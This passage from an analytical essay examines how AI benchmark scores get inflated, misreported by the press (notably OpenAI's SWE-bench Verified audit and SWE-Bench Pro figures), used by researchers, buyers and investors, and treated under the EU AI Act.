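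Hardt accepts this limit. The ImageNet programs mostly learned from the same images, but language models learn from different and often secret collections of text, so one may have had much more training on material like the test than another. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured the effect on 56 models. With equal computing power for training, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about seven points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance.

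Models can practise multiple-choice questions without seeing the actual test questions, so this is different from contamination. It isn't cheating either, and a customer may welcome a model that has had this practice. But the seven points don't reflect broader knowledge.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Two randomly chosen benchmarks agreed on which of two randomly chosen models was better about 76% of the time. (The paper reports this as an average Kendall's τ of 0.52. Without ties, the share of agreement is (1 + τ)/2.) When every model received the same training before each test, agreement rose to about 88%. Both figures are probably too high for the models at the top of a leaderboard, because the sample ran from tiny models to ones two hundred times larger, and many of those pairs are easy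 to rank.

Other results differ on whether models keep their rank from one test to another. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models that convert text into numbers for searching and found a similar order on artificial library records and on two real collections. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that models typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and more practical tasks.

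Rankings can also look stable when scores are inflated. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) repeatedly scored models on random halves of an 899-question test, and the leader kept first place in 94% of trials, though the paper warns that gaps below about two points mean little. Resampling like this is a good check on luck, but it can't detect inflation, because a model that had memorised a quarter of the questions would also have memorised about a quarter of each half.

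Composite rankings have another weakness, which Hardt takes from voting theory. On some of them, adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. Suppose an index counts how many rivals each model beats on each benchmark and adds up the wins. Model A beats model B on the first benchmark and B beats A on the second, so they tie. Now add a third model that scores below both on the first benchmark and between B and A on the second. B then has three wins and A has two, although neither model's scores have changed. A plain average of percentages doesn't have this problem.

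In *Compass and certificate*, Stanford researcher Koyejo says a benchmark may be "a bad thermometer and a good compass", meaning that its scores can be wrong even when its ranking of models is right. This description fits Recht's experiment better than a table of self-reported scores, because developers choose their own harnesses and number of tries, so their errors can differ. CAIS's rerun showed that changing the harness can be enough to swap the positions of two leading models.

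### How researchers use rankings they distrust

In theory, readers could protect themselves by treating leaderboards with suspicion. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they chose models. Three worked on language processing, two on how people use computers, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two were postdoctoral researchers. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and a single researcher conducted and coded them all.

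Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew. One put the share at 90%. Seven knew that developers can game fixed benchmarks, and one mentioned the Llama 4 episode. All eight preferred rankings based on people's votes, although five raised the possibility that votes could be manipulated.

The paradox in the title is that participants distrusted leaderboards and used them anyway. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space", a rough first guess to narrow the options before testing. According to the paper's text, all eight combined doubt with use, but in its chart only six have the sceptical but practical attitude and only three use leaderboards as a filter. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards until the interviewer showed participants examples of both kinds, so some of the unanimous preference for voting may have been a first impression.

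Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common any of this is from eight people recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts. The study also relied on what people said they did and didn't track their choices. A colleague's recommendation may reflect a leaderboard the colleague had looked at, but the study didn't trace where the advice came from.

An inflated score can mislead a researcher who uses a ranking only to make a shortlist. A researcher who tests the top five models will probably notice if one is worse than its score. But if that model's inflated score pushed a better one into sixth place, the tests won't reveal the mistake, because they don't include the sixth model.

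## What does press coverage change in a number?

Leaderboards list scores in a table, but journalists have to describe them in sentences, where it is easy to leave out qualifiers. Reports that dropped the word "experimental" made Llama 4 Maverick look better than it was. Reports can also drop qualifiers from criticism of a benchmark, as happened with OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified.

### How 82 tasks became 297

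OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 hard tasks it audited. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI made clear that the 59.4% applied to the audited tasks, but it didn't publish the other two figures, so reporters who wanted a figure for the whole benchmark had to work it out themselves.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of "the benchmark's tasks" were flawed, but OpenAI's percentage covered only some of the tasks. Applied to all 500, it would mean 297 flawed tasks, more than three times as many as OpenAI found. The best published score at the time, 80.9%, should have raised doubts. If 297 tasks rejected correct solutions, a model with that score would have had to pass about 200 of them, even if it passed all 203 sound tasks.

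On the day of OpenAI's announcement, gentic.news' *The Benchmark Crisis* (2026) repeated that 59.4% of tasks were flawed, with The Decoder as its only source. In May, theorydelta's *SWE-bench Verified abandoned after audit found 59% test flaws* (2026) also applied the figure to the benchmark's tasks in general. It rated the finding "independently-confirmed", although the only test audit it mentions is OpenAI's own.

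A second version began with *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a Latent Space podcast interview with two OpenAI researchers, Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins. In the transcript, Watkins says that "over half" of the problems they investigated had a fault. In the written notes, the host changed this to more than 60% of "remaining problems" being unsolvable. The true share was slightly under 60%, and OpenAI had called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", which is a little weaker than unsolvable.

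The word "remaining" was a bigger problem than the rounding because it is ambiguous. The notes mention the 138 tasks just before, so a careful reader can guess that it refers to them. But it could also mean the 95 or so tasks that the best model still failed, or the 362 that OpenAI left out of the audit. Sixty percent of each group is about 83, 57 and 217 tasks, respectively.

In *OpenAI just retired SWE-bench Verified*, Morelli then attributed the podcast host's version to OpenAI, writing that the company "estimates over 60% of the remaining problems are effectively unsolvable". Anyone who read the claim there would think it came from the people who did the audit.

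Some articles kept the denominator but made other errors. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’* (2026) gave the 138 tasks correctly but named GPT-5.2, instead of o3, as the model that had repeatedly failed them. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* kept the word "audited", but dated OpenAI's February post to 27 April and added that the faulty tests let wrong fixes pass. OpenAI's audit had found tests that reject correct fixes.

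CodingFleet also reported the audit correctly but changed one word in a quotation. OpenAI had written that SWE-Bench Pro "is not perfect" but suffers less from contamination than SWE-bench Verified. CodingFleet's version replaces Pro with Verified, so OpenAI appears to recommend Verified as less contaminated than Verified.

Dropping the denominator from a percentage can reverse a comparison. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Unlike the 59% reported for the older SWE-bench Verified, that figure applied to the whole benchmark. As shares of the whole benchmark, the known faults come to 16.4% for Verified and between 27.4% and 34.1% for Pro. A reader who remembers only 59% and 30% will conclude that Verified was twice as bad, which these shares certainly don't support. They don't prove that Pro is worse either, because the audits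 used different categories of fault and neither covered every task.

### Where the 23% came from

Many of the same articles reported that scores fell from 70% or more on SWE-bench Verified to about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro. The 23% figure comes from Scale AI, the data company that built the new benchmark. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) reported in *SWE-Bench Pro* that GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the 731 public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. On its results web page, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale called this a "massive performance drop" and attributed it to the new benchmark's difficulty and realism. Scale also advertised the benchmark as resistant to contamination, but it didn't claim that the drop measured contamination.

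Later writers changed the details. Moen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* that models fell from 80% to roughly 23%, then gave Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro as 79.2%. Anthropic reported 53.4% for that model. In its article, theorydelta attributed GPT-5's 23.3% to GPT-5.2 "as of May 2026" and advised readers to expect 20–25% from the strongest models.

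Morelli's article names GPT-5.4 as the leader on SWE-Bench Pro with 59.1%, but later describes "the current 23% top score" as leaving room for perhaps 18 months of progress. Both numbers probably came from Scale. In October 2026, the introduction to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, still put top models at around 23%, while the table below it showed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leading with 61.5%. A writer could therefore copy the introduction accurately and repeat an outdated figure.

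The 23% also depended on how Scale AI had run the models. On a project page, Scale later published runs with no cap on cost and a limit of 250 turns, and the same models did much better in them. A turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result.

| Scores on SWE-Bench Pro | First table, 2025 | Project page | Leaderboard, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
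| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Highest score listed | 23.3% | 43.7% | 61.5% |

Scale Labs explains that some of its older results come from runs with a capped cost and a limit of 50 turns. The scores in the first table are probably among them, although the paper gives the limit as 200 turns. GPT-5's later runs also used high reasoning effort, which isn't listed in the first table. Whatever the exact cause, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 25 points on the same tasks. If GPT-5's score had been 41.8% from the start, its drop from 70% would have been 28 points instead of 47.

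OpenAI used the low figure too. In July it wrote that models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months, a gain of 57 points, but it did not mention the limits on the first runs. Measured from 43.7%, the best score on the project page, the gain is about 37 points, which is still fast progress.

### Why a harder test can't show how much was leakage

Several writers treated the drop in scores from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro as a measure of how much models had memorised. Clauday compared Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% on Verified with its 45.9% on Pro and concluded that "half the apparent skill was leakage". CodeSOTA called the 27-point gap between the top scores on each benchmark the "clearest evidence" that Verified had become unreliable. According to theorydelta, Verified inflates performance "by at least 47 percentage points".

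To see what is wrong with this, let p₁ be the share of Verified tasks a model can solve by its own ability, p₂ the share of Pro tasks, and c the share of Verified it has memorised. Assume that it has memorised nothing from Pro. By the earlier formula for contamination, its Verified score is p₁ + c(1 − p₁), so the gap between its two scores is

(p₁ − p₂) + c(1 − p₁)

The first part comes from the difference in difficulty and the second from leakage, but we know only their sum. Each row here would produce the same two scores, 70% and 23%.

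| Ability on Verified (p₁) | Share memorised (c) | Points due to difficulty | Points due to leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 47 | 0 |
| 60% | 25% | 37 | 10 |
| 23% | 61% | 0 | 47 |

Leakage can't explain the whole gap, because Verified's tasks are easier than Pro's. Deng and colleagues point out that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded tasks with fixes of ten lines or fewer from Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. In the podcast, Watkins estimated that about 90% of Verified's tasks would take an expert less than an hour.

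The 47 points is closer to a maximum for the leakage than to the minimum that theorydelta calls it, at least if Pro is clean and the model ran under similar conditions on both benchmarks. theorydelta concedes that harder tasks may explain part of the gap. Clauday's "half" is even less plausible, because if half of Opus 4.5's 80.9% were leakage, its real ability on Verified would be about 40%, which is lower than its score on the harder benchmark.

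None of this rules out contamination in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's evidence of contamination was that the models could reproduce fixes from memory, which doesn't depend on SWE-bench Pro. Measuring how many points contamination added would require new tasks of the same difficulty that the models couldn't have seen in training, preferably built by the same method from the same projects.

Even a private test doesn't settle whether leakage inflated a public score if its tasks differ from the public ones. Scale ran models on 276 tasks from startups' private code, and GPT-5's score fell from 23.3% on the public tasks to 14.9%. Deng and colleagues attributed the fall to the greater complexity of business software, though a reader looking for leakage could take it as evidence. Scale also has 858 unpublished tasks that resemble the public ones but come from other projects. Comparing scores on those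 would be more informative, and Scale says it is holding them back to check for overfitting later.

### Reporting that questioned the score

The Markup's 2024 investigation was more useful than coverage that only repeats or attacks a number. Google's chief executive had said that Gemini was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The Markup's reporters read dozens of papers and datasets to see what tests like this contained, and asked some of the people who had built them what the scores meant.

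Rowan Zellers, lead author of HellaSwag, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning, said "we kind of just made these benchmarks up". The linguist Emily Bender said that, in every case she knew of, the creators hadn't established that their benchmark measured understanding. When The Markup asked Google for comment, a spokesperson said the company's research papers acknowledge problems such as data leakage.

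The Markup didn't rerun any model, so it couldn't say whether 90.0% was too high. It questioned whether the score supported the claim attached to it, which a reporter can do without a computing budget. The tests it examined are now old, but its questions would have been just as useful in February 2026, when a reporter needed only to ask what the 59.4% was a percentage of.

Latent Space's host asked Watkins what the highest score was that a model could honestly get on SWE-bench Verified. Watkins replied that it was hard to say, but that models might already have reached it. The claim in the notes was less cautious, so people who read only the summary got a worse account than those who listened to the interview.

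### What studies of AI news have counted

Researchers who study AI news have mostly looked at its tone and subjects. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that most studies find the coverage positive overall. It also cites work by Nguyen and Hekman, who found that a small group of journalists wrote a disproportionate share of the articles. If that is still true, one mistaken belief about a benchmark could end up in many stories.

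Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* uses several studies to reject technologists' common complaint that the press is relentlessly negative. Felix Simon, a researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, said journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value.

Tone is a poor guide to accuracy. The Decoder's article on SWE-bench Verified was sceptical throughout, and even suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to discredit the benchmark, but it still got the main figure wrong. A study that counted positive and negative articles would probably have classed it as critical without detecting the error.

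No study appears to have followed benchmark scores from developers' announcements into the news and counted how many lost a qualifier. The few articles described here weren't chosen at random, so they can't show how often this happens. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates developers, evaluators and a news outlet that chooses its headlines partly from changes on leaderboards. It proposes varying the outlet's interests to see whether developers' investment follows the coverage. But the programmers chose how much weight the simulated outlet gives to leaderboards, so the simulation can't show how much weight real journalists give them.

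### What AI search tools do with old facts

People increasingly get their news from AI assistants, which may repeat a number long after its source has changed. In the largest test of their accuracy, the assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025). The BBC led the test with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

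*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster DW, reports notable flaws in 53% of the answers DW's journalists checked and problems of factual accuracy in 29%. Some of the errors were old facts given as current ones. One assistant still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office, and Jens Stoltenberg still appeared as head of NATO. The top score on a benchmark goes out of date in the same way when a higher score replaces it.

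Techdirt's *Tow Center Study Again Shows “AI” Sucks At Conveying Accurate News* reports that 19% of the AI answers in an earlier BBC study introduced incorrect statements, numbers or dates, and that 13% altered or invented quotations. It also describes a study in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked chatbots basic questions about news articles, and they got more than 60% wrong.

These results are from 2025, and newer assistants may do better. None of the studies tested assistants on benchmark scores or on figures their publishers had withdrawn, so we don't know how often an assistant would give 23% as the current best score on SWE-Bench Pro.

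*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites research showing that AI search engines sometimes answer from memory without searching the web, so their answers can be as old as the training data. An assistant that does search might find Scale's leaderboard page and take the 23% from the introduction instead of the 61.5% from the table. It might also find OpenAI's February post, which still recommends SWE-Bench Pro and has no note about the July retraction. In either case, the user could be misled even if the assistant linked to the right page.

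Many users of AI models wouldn't see where the number came from. In a 2026 Canadian audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked AI models about 140 news articles with web search turned on. Of the answers, 52% linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

Machine-written summaries don't always make a number worse. A Russian summary of *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* put the 138 tasks back into the sentence about unsolvable problems. That sentence was clearer than the host's notes, though the summary kept the "more than 60%". The gentic.news article copied The Decoder's mistake, but it was labelled as AI-generated and named its single source, so a reader could quickly trace the error.

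Newspapers are seldom so open about using AI. MediaPost describes a study of 100 newspaper articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. The study found that 95% of the authors and 91% of the publishers hadn't disclosed any use of AI. Everything-PR notes that Pangram Labs, the company behind the detector, helped conduct the study. The detector may have flagged some human-written articles by mistake, and their authors would have had nothing to disclose.

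## Do buyers and investors act on benchmark scores?

A buyer can see an inflated score, say that benchmarks matter, and still choose a model for its price. Writers on benchmarks often fail to distinguish seeing a score or calling benchmarks important from buying a model because of its score. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies use coding scores "to decide which tools to buy and adopt". Ganhotra's example is an imaginary engineering director who sees 70% on SWE-bench Verified in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The article's evidence about real buyers is a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs, which reportedly found that outside scores had become "a routine input to model selection".

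### What the technology chiefs said

The survey comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. For *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed chief information officers in 15 industries and spoke to more than two dozen buyers. They reported that companies were "increasingly referencing external benchmarks", such as Arena, as an "initial filter". According to the chart for this finding, they asked how companies evaluate model performance, but the text gives no percentages for the answers.

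"Routine input" is a fair description of benchmark scores that companies use to narrow their options, but the scores don't determine the final choice. Wang and colleagues wrote that companies' own tests and feedback from developers were still critical. One technology leader told them, "we definitely look at the external benchmarks. But you still need to assess yourself."

The original called outside benchmarks "quasi-'Magic Quadrants'", after the charts in which the research firm Gartner sorts software suppliers. In another retelling, SaaStr, a site about business software, dropped the "quasi-" and wrote that these benchmarks "have become the new 'Magic Quadrant'", but it kept the points about initial filtering and companies' own tests.

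Other answers in the survey suggest that buyers consider much more than scores. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy, and one leader said that price mattered more now that most models did well enough at most tasks. Many of the technology chiefs said they had bought the business version of ChatGPT because their employees already loved it. The firm's next survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), found that 65% of companies preferred products from established suppliers when these were available, for reasons that included trust and simpler purchasing.

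In the 2026 survey, Andreessen Horowitz disclosed that it invests in OpenAI and warned that the participants weren't a random sample and might be ahead of other companies in adopting AI. Executives also have a reason to describe their purchasing as rigorous. The 2025 survey is decent evidence that some large buyers look at outside benchmarks, but it can't show how many purchases would have been different without the benchmarks.

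Sierra Ventures, another investor, is more dismissive of benchmarks. Its survey, *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?*, reports that many companies build their own evaluations and calls generic benchmarks "meaningless" for specialised tasks. Sierra was looking for gaps that start-ups could fill, so it had some incentive to find existing tests inadequate.

### A low score hurts more than a high one helps

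For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmark scores. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but a poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it adopted. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

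People who worked on products usually wanted more than a score. A software developer had never seen anyone "do anything super critical based on a benchmark". The developer had read through MMLU's questions, found many irrelevant or wrong, and recommended testing each model on the task it would do. An AI engineer was building benchmarks for particular industries and kept the data secret so that model providers couldn't train on it. A chief technology officer's company had its staff judge answers by hand and used no automated tests, because the differences that mattered to its customers were too subtle for them.

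Hardy and colleagues also counted the passages in which people described a benchmark's effect on a decision. The result determined the decision in ten passages, influenced it in 14, and had no effect in two. One person could account for several passages. Many of the 19 people were also building models or benchmarks, which is different from choosing a model to buy.

If buyers mainly use scores to eliminate models, inflation matters only for models near the cut-off. Suppose a buyer drops every model that scores below 70%, and the candidates' true scores are spread evenly between 50% and 90%. An extra six points changes the result only for models with true scores between 64% and 70%, or 15% of the candidates. If one in five of the shortlisted models then wins the contract, the inflation raises a random candidate's chance of a sale by about three percentage points. Even that estimate is too high,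 because a model that needed the extra points is weaker than the others on the shortlist and should do worse in the buyer's own trial. The effect is much larger if the buyer skips the trial.

Some buyers might choose a model by its benchmark score without knowing what the score means. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how they selected models. Even technical staff didn't know benchmarks such as MMLU and struggled to say what a score meant for their work. Yet they also said that seeing raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another did about as well in practice and suited the city's values better. One researcher interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues also didn't know what it meant "if MMLU is 68% or 72%".

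So a buyer who can't interpret benchmark scores may rely on them more, because their order is the only part the buyer understands. Amsterdam's staff predicted this about themselves, but Samson and colleagues didn't test the prediction by showing them scores and recording their choices.

To solve this, the city converted scores into ratings from one to five. This hides differences too small to matter, but it can enlarge an error near a boundary. If each rating covered 20 points, inflating scores by five points would leave three-quarters of models with the same rating and push the rest up a whole step. The factuality rating also draws on shortened versions of MMLU and another public test, so a model that had memorised their answers could still get a better rating, and a city official would see only that rating.

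Buyers have another reason to run their own tests. Gans (2026) argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that even a correct average can point to the wrong model, because organisations do different mixtures of work. Suppose one model succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 50% of letters, and another at 70% and 65%. With equal weights, the first model averages 70% and the second 67.5%. For an office whose work is 80% letters and 20% coding, the first averages 58% and the second 66%. Gans recommends that providers publish results by task type so that buyers can apply their own weights.

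### What buyers actually use

Purchase records don't depend on buyers' accounts of their own behavior. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies sales of language models to businesses through OpenRouter, a marketplace used mainly by app developers, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Three of the four researchers had ties to Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models. The researchers measured each model's use in tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and matched it to the model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which the paper puts on a scale from 0 to 1.

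Buyers on OpenRouter mostly didn't choose the model at the top of the index. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. The typical score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year as better models came out.

Buyers also didn't choose models only by points per dollar. Open-source models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same index score, yet their share of tokens peaked at 45% in August 2025 and was back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers may worry about brand, privacy and support. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that very popular models on Hugging Face didn't always get better test results.

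When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely changed. This looks more like existing customers upgrading than like buyers moving to whichever company had the best score. But the usage figures don't show why customers upgraded, and some may have done so because of the scores in Anthropic's launch post.

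Suppose researchers did find that higher-scoring models sold better. They would still have to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the ability behind it. Let a model's use be

u = βs + γa + noise

where s is its published score and a its real ability. The effect of the number itself is β. If the score is ability plus some inflation b, and inflation is unrelated to ability, then a simple regression of use on scores gives a slope of

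β + γ × Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(b))

If nobody looks at scores, β is zero, but the slope is still positive because good models tend to score well and customers notice their quality. Caoui (2025) provides some evidence for this second route, finding that people's judgements of quality in randomised comparisons of models' answers were strongly associated with benchmark performance.

To isolate β, researchers need a score that changes while the model stays the same. This happened in June 2026, when Artificial Analysis replaced one benchmark in its coding index and GPT-5.5's score rose by 11 points. Researchers could compare the change in GPT-5.5's use over the following weeks with the change for similar models whose scores hardly moved. If buyers followed the index, GPT-5.5 should have gained customers even though the model had not changed. Demirer and colleagues' data end too early for this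 test.

Another study examined whether buyers who follow the scores get what they expect. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tracked the changes that programmers submitted through Claude Code, which records the model's name, during a period when they lost access to Claude Fable 5 and then got it back. Anthropic had reported 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, but the study found that the 10.8-point advantage didn't bring more completed work. Speed and usage limits may have changed along with the model, so the result doesn't show that the two models were equally capable. It does reflect what customers get, since speed and limits are part of the product. The study assumes that users choose a model by its score.

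### What public purchasers ask for

Governments have to put their requirements in writing, so their documents could show whether a score decides a purchase. The White House budget office (OMB) sets the rules for US federal agencies. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells them to ensure that the AI systems they buy are "fit for purpose". Under that standard, each agency decides what evidence it needs.

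A second OMB memo, from December 2025, comes closer to requiring benchmark scores. It requires the language models that agencies buy to meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) says suppliers may have to disclose information to agencies that can include "results of bias evaluations or benchmark scores". In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) instructed its contracting staff to include the memo's requirements in their purchasing.

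In European examples, buyers put more weight on their own tasks. Luxembourg's GovTech Lab asks in a specification for each candidate model's "overall capabilities", which a supplier could presumably show with public scores. It also asks for an evaluation of whether each model can "provide a relevant answer to each use case". Britain's Ministry of Defence tests suppliers' models before purchase in a "Model Arena", according to Advai (2025), a company that supplies the system. Advai says the system can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot in half the time, but the company has a commercial interest in that claim.

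None of these requirements is a minimum score or a place on a leaderboard. A handful of documents can't show how rare such conditions are across thousands of tenders, and private companies may never publish their requirements.

A minimum score would be easy to game. A tender might require 80% on a 500-task benchmark. A model with an independent 78% chance of solving each task would reach that score on a single run about 15% of the time, but the best of ten runs would reach it about 80% of the time. The buyer would have to specify the number of runs as well as the harness and the model version.

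A supplier's proposal can include benchmark results and a model card and still not show a public agency which model and configuration produced the results, as tairc points out in *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*. An agency that had bought Llama 4 Maverick for its score of 1417 would have needed that information.

### Bets and share prices

Benchmark scores decide who gets paid in some prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Polymarket, among others, has offered contracts on which company will lead the Arena ranking on a given date. A winning contract typically pays one dollar, so someone who pays 40 cents for it should believe that the company has a better than 40% chance of leading. These traders only need to predict the ranking, so they can trade on it without believing that Arena measures ability.

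The contract therefore pays out the same whether the rating is inflated or accurate. If two models' true ratings are five points apart and each is measured with a standard error of five points, the weaker one will rank ahead about 24% of the time by luck. If the weaker model's developer picked it as the best of ten equally good private variants, its rating starts almost eight points too high on average, which is enough to put it ahead until new votes dilute the error. The contract also has to specify which version of the leaderboard counts, because style control can change the order without any change in the votes.

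The price of such a contract is a forecast of the Arena ranking. A journalist or investor who quotes it as a forecast of which model will be best repeats the errors in the Arena score.

There is much less evidence about ordinary investors. A venture capitalist told Hardy and colleagues that "public benchmarking has become like propaganda" and that benchmarks were a poor guide to whether a young company would succeed. This is one person's view, given without data on actual investments, and it conflicts with Willison's remark, also made without data, that billions depend on Arena scores.

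Research on share prices has looked at AI use, which may or may not follow benchmark scores. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026), in *AI Premium*, relate market returns to how people use AI and find a premium that extends beyond technology companies but is absent in emerging markets, including China.

The usual way to measure the effect of a score would be an event study. Researchers estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then look for an unusual movement on the day of the news:

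abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe the share's usual behaviour. A developer normally publishes its scores in the same hour as the model, its price and its new features, so an unusual return on launch day could be a reaction to any of them. A correction is easier to interpret because only the number changes. Meta's shares were trading during the Llama 4 correction in April 2025, but the US was announcing tariffs that week and the whole market moved by several percent in a day, so any effect of a leaderboard place would have been very hard to see.

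## How do benchmark scores enter policy and safety decisions?

A company that sells a model wants high scores, but a regulator or safety team may treat those same scores as a reason to restrict it. An inflated score can therefore make regulators and safety teams too cautious as well as not cautious enough. Scores reach them through laws, reference reports, and the rules developers set for themselves.

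### What the EU AI Act does with a score

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could harm health, safety or society on a large scale. Under Article 51 (reprinted at ai-act-law.eu), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Assessors must judge these capabilities with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks".

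The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also put a model in the class by its own decision. It must then consider the criteria listed in DATUREX's *Annex XIII*, which include the model's size, its training data and its number of users. Benchmarks come under point (e), along with other evaluations of what the model can do, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. In an answer about AI agents, the Commission wrote that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The annex doesn't name a benchmark or set a minimum score.

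So far, the Act sorts models mainly by the computing power used to train them. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that figure before training begins, and it doesn't change if the model memorises test answers or is tested with a different harness. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model isn't among the most advanced.

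In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks the developer to include benchmark results, measured or forecast, in that argument. This reverses the usual incentive, because a developer that wants to avoid the extra duties gains from a low score. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite varied about tenfold with the harness, so a developer could get a low score by choosing a weak harness and describing it truthfully. But a developer that has advertised a high score to customers would have trouble explaining a low one to the Commission.

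A rival's inflated score could also help a developer seeking an exemption, since the law compares each model with the best ones. Suppose the leading model can solve 72% of a benchmark but scores 80% because of contamination, and the developer of an uncontaminated model that can solve 70% asks for an exemption. The real gap is two points, but the Commission would see ten. The Commission also considers computing power and other evidence, which limits the harm one bad score can do.

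*Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's abilities and risks. An outside study that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to meet that standard. It combines existing benchmarks using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which models differ most. Officials could then look for models near the top of that single scale.

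Combining scores in this way dilutes an error in one of them. If k benchmarks have equal weight and every pair of them correlates at r, an error of one standard deviation on one benchmark moves the combined measure by

1 / √(k(1 + (k − 1)r))

of its own standard deviation. With nine benchmarks and a correlation of 0.75, that is about an eighth. As with other composite indices, this protection fails if training on test-like questions raises all the scores together.

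The Commission seems in no hurry to settle any of this. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) described an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that made reviewing the computing threshold a priority for the year and gave systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. The Commission still hadn't committed to changing it.

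Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those with models in the systemic-risk class (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers in that class must evaluate their models with standardised protocols, so they have to produce test results even if their models were classified on computing power alone.

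Officials have little independent evidence to check those results against. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to systemic risks, but in late November it was still defining the scope of its work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results itself.

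### What the Commission's own researchers think of benchmarks

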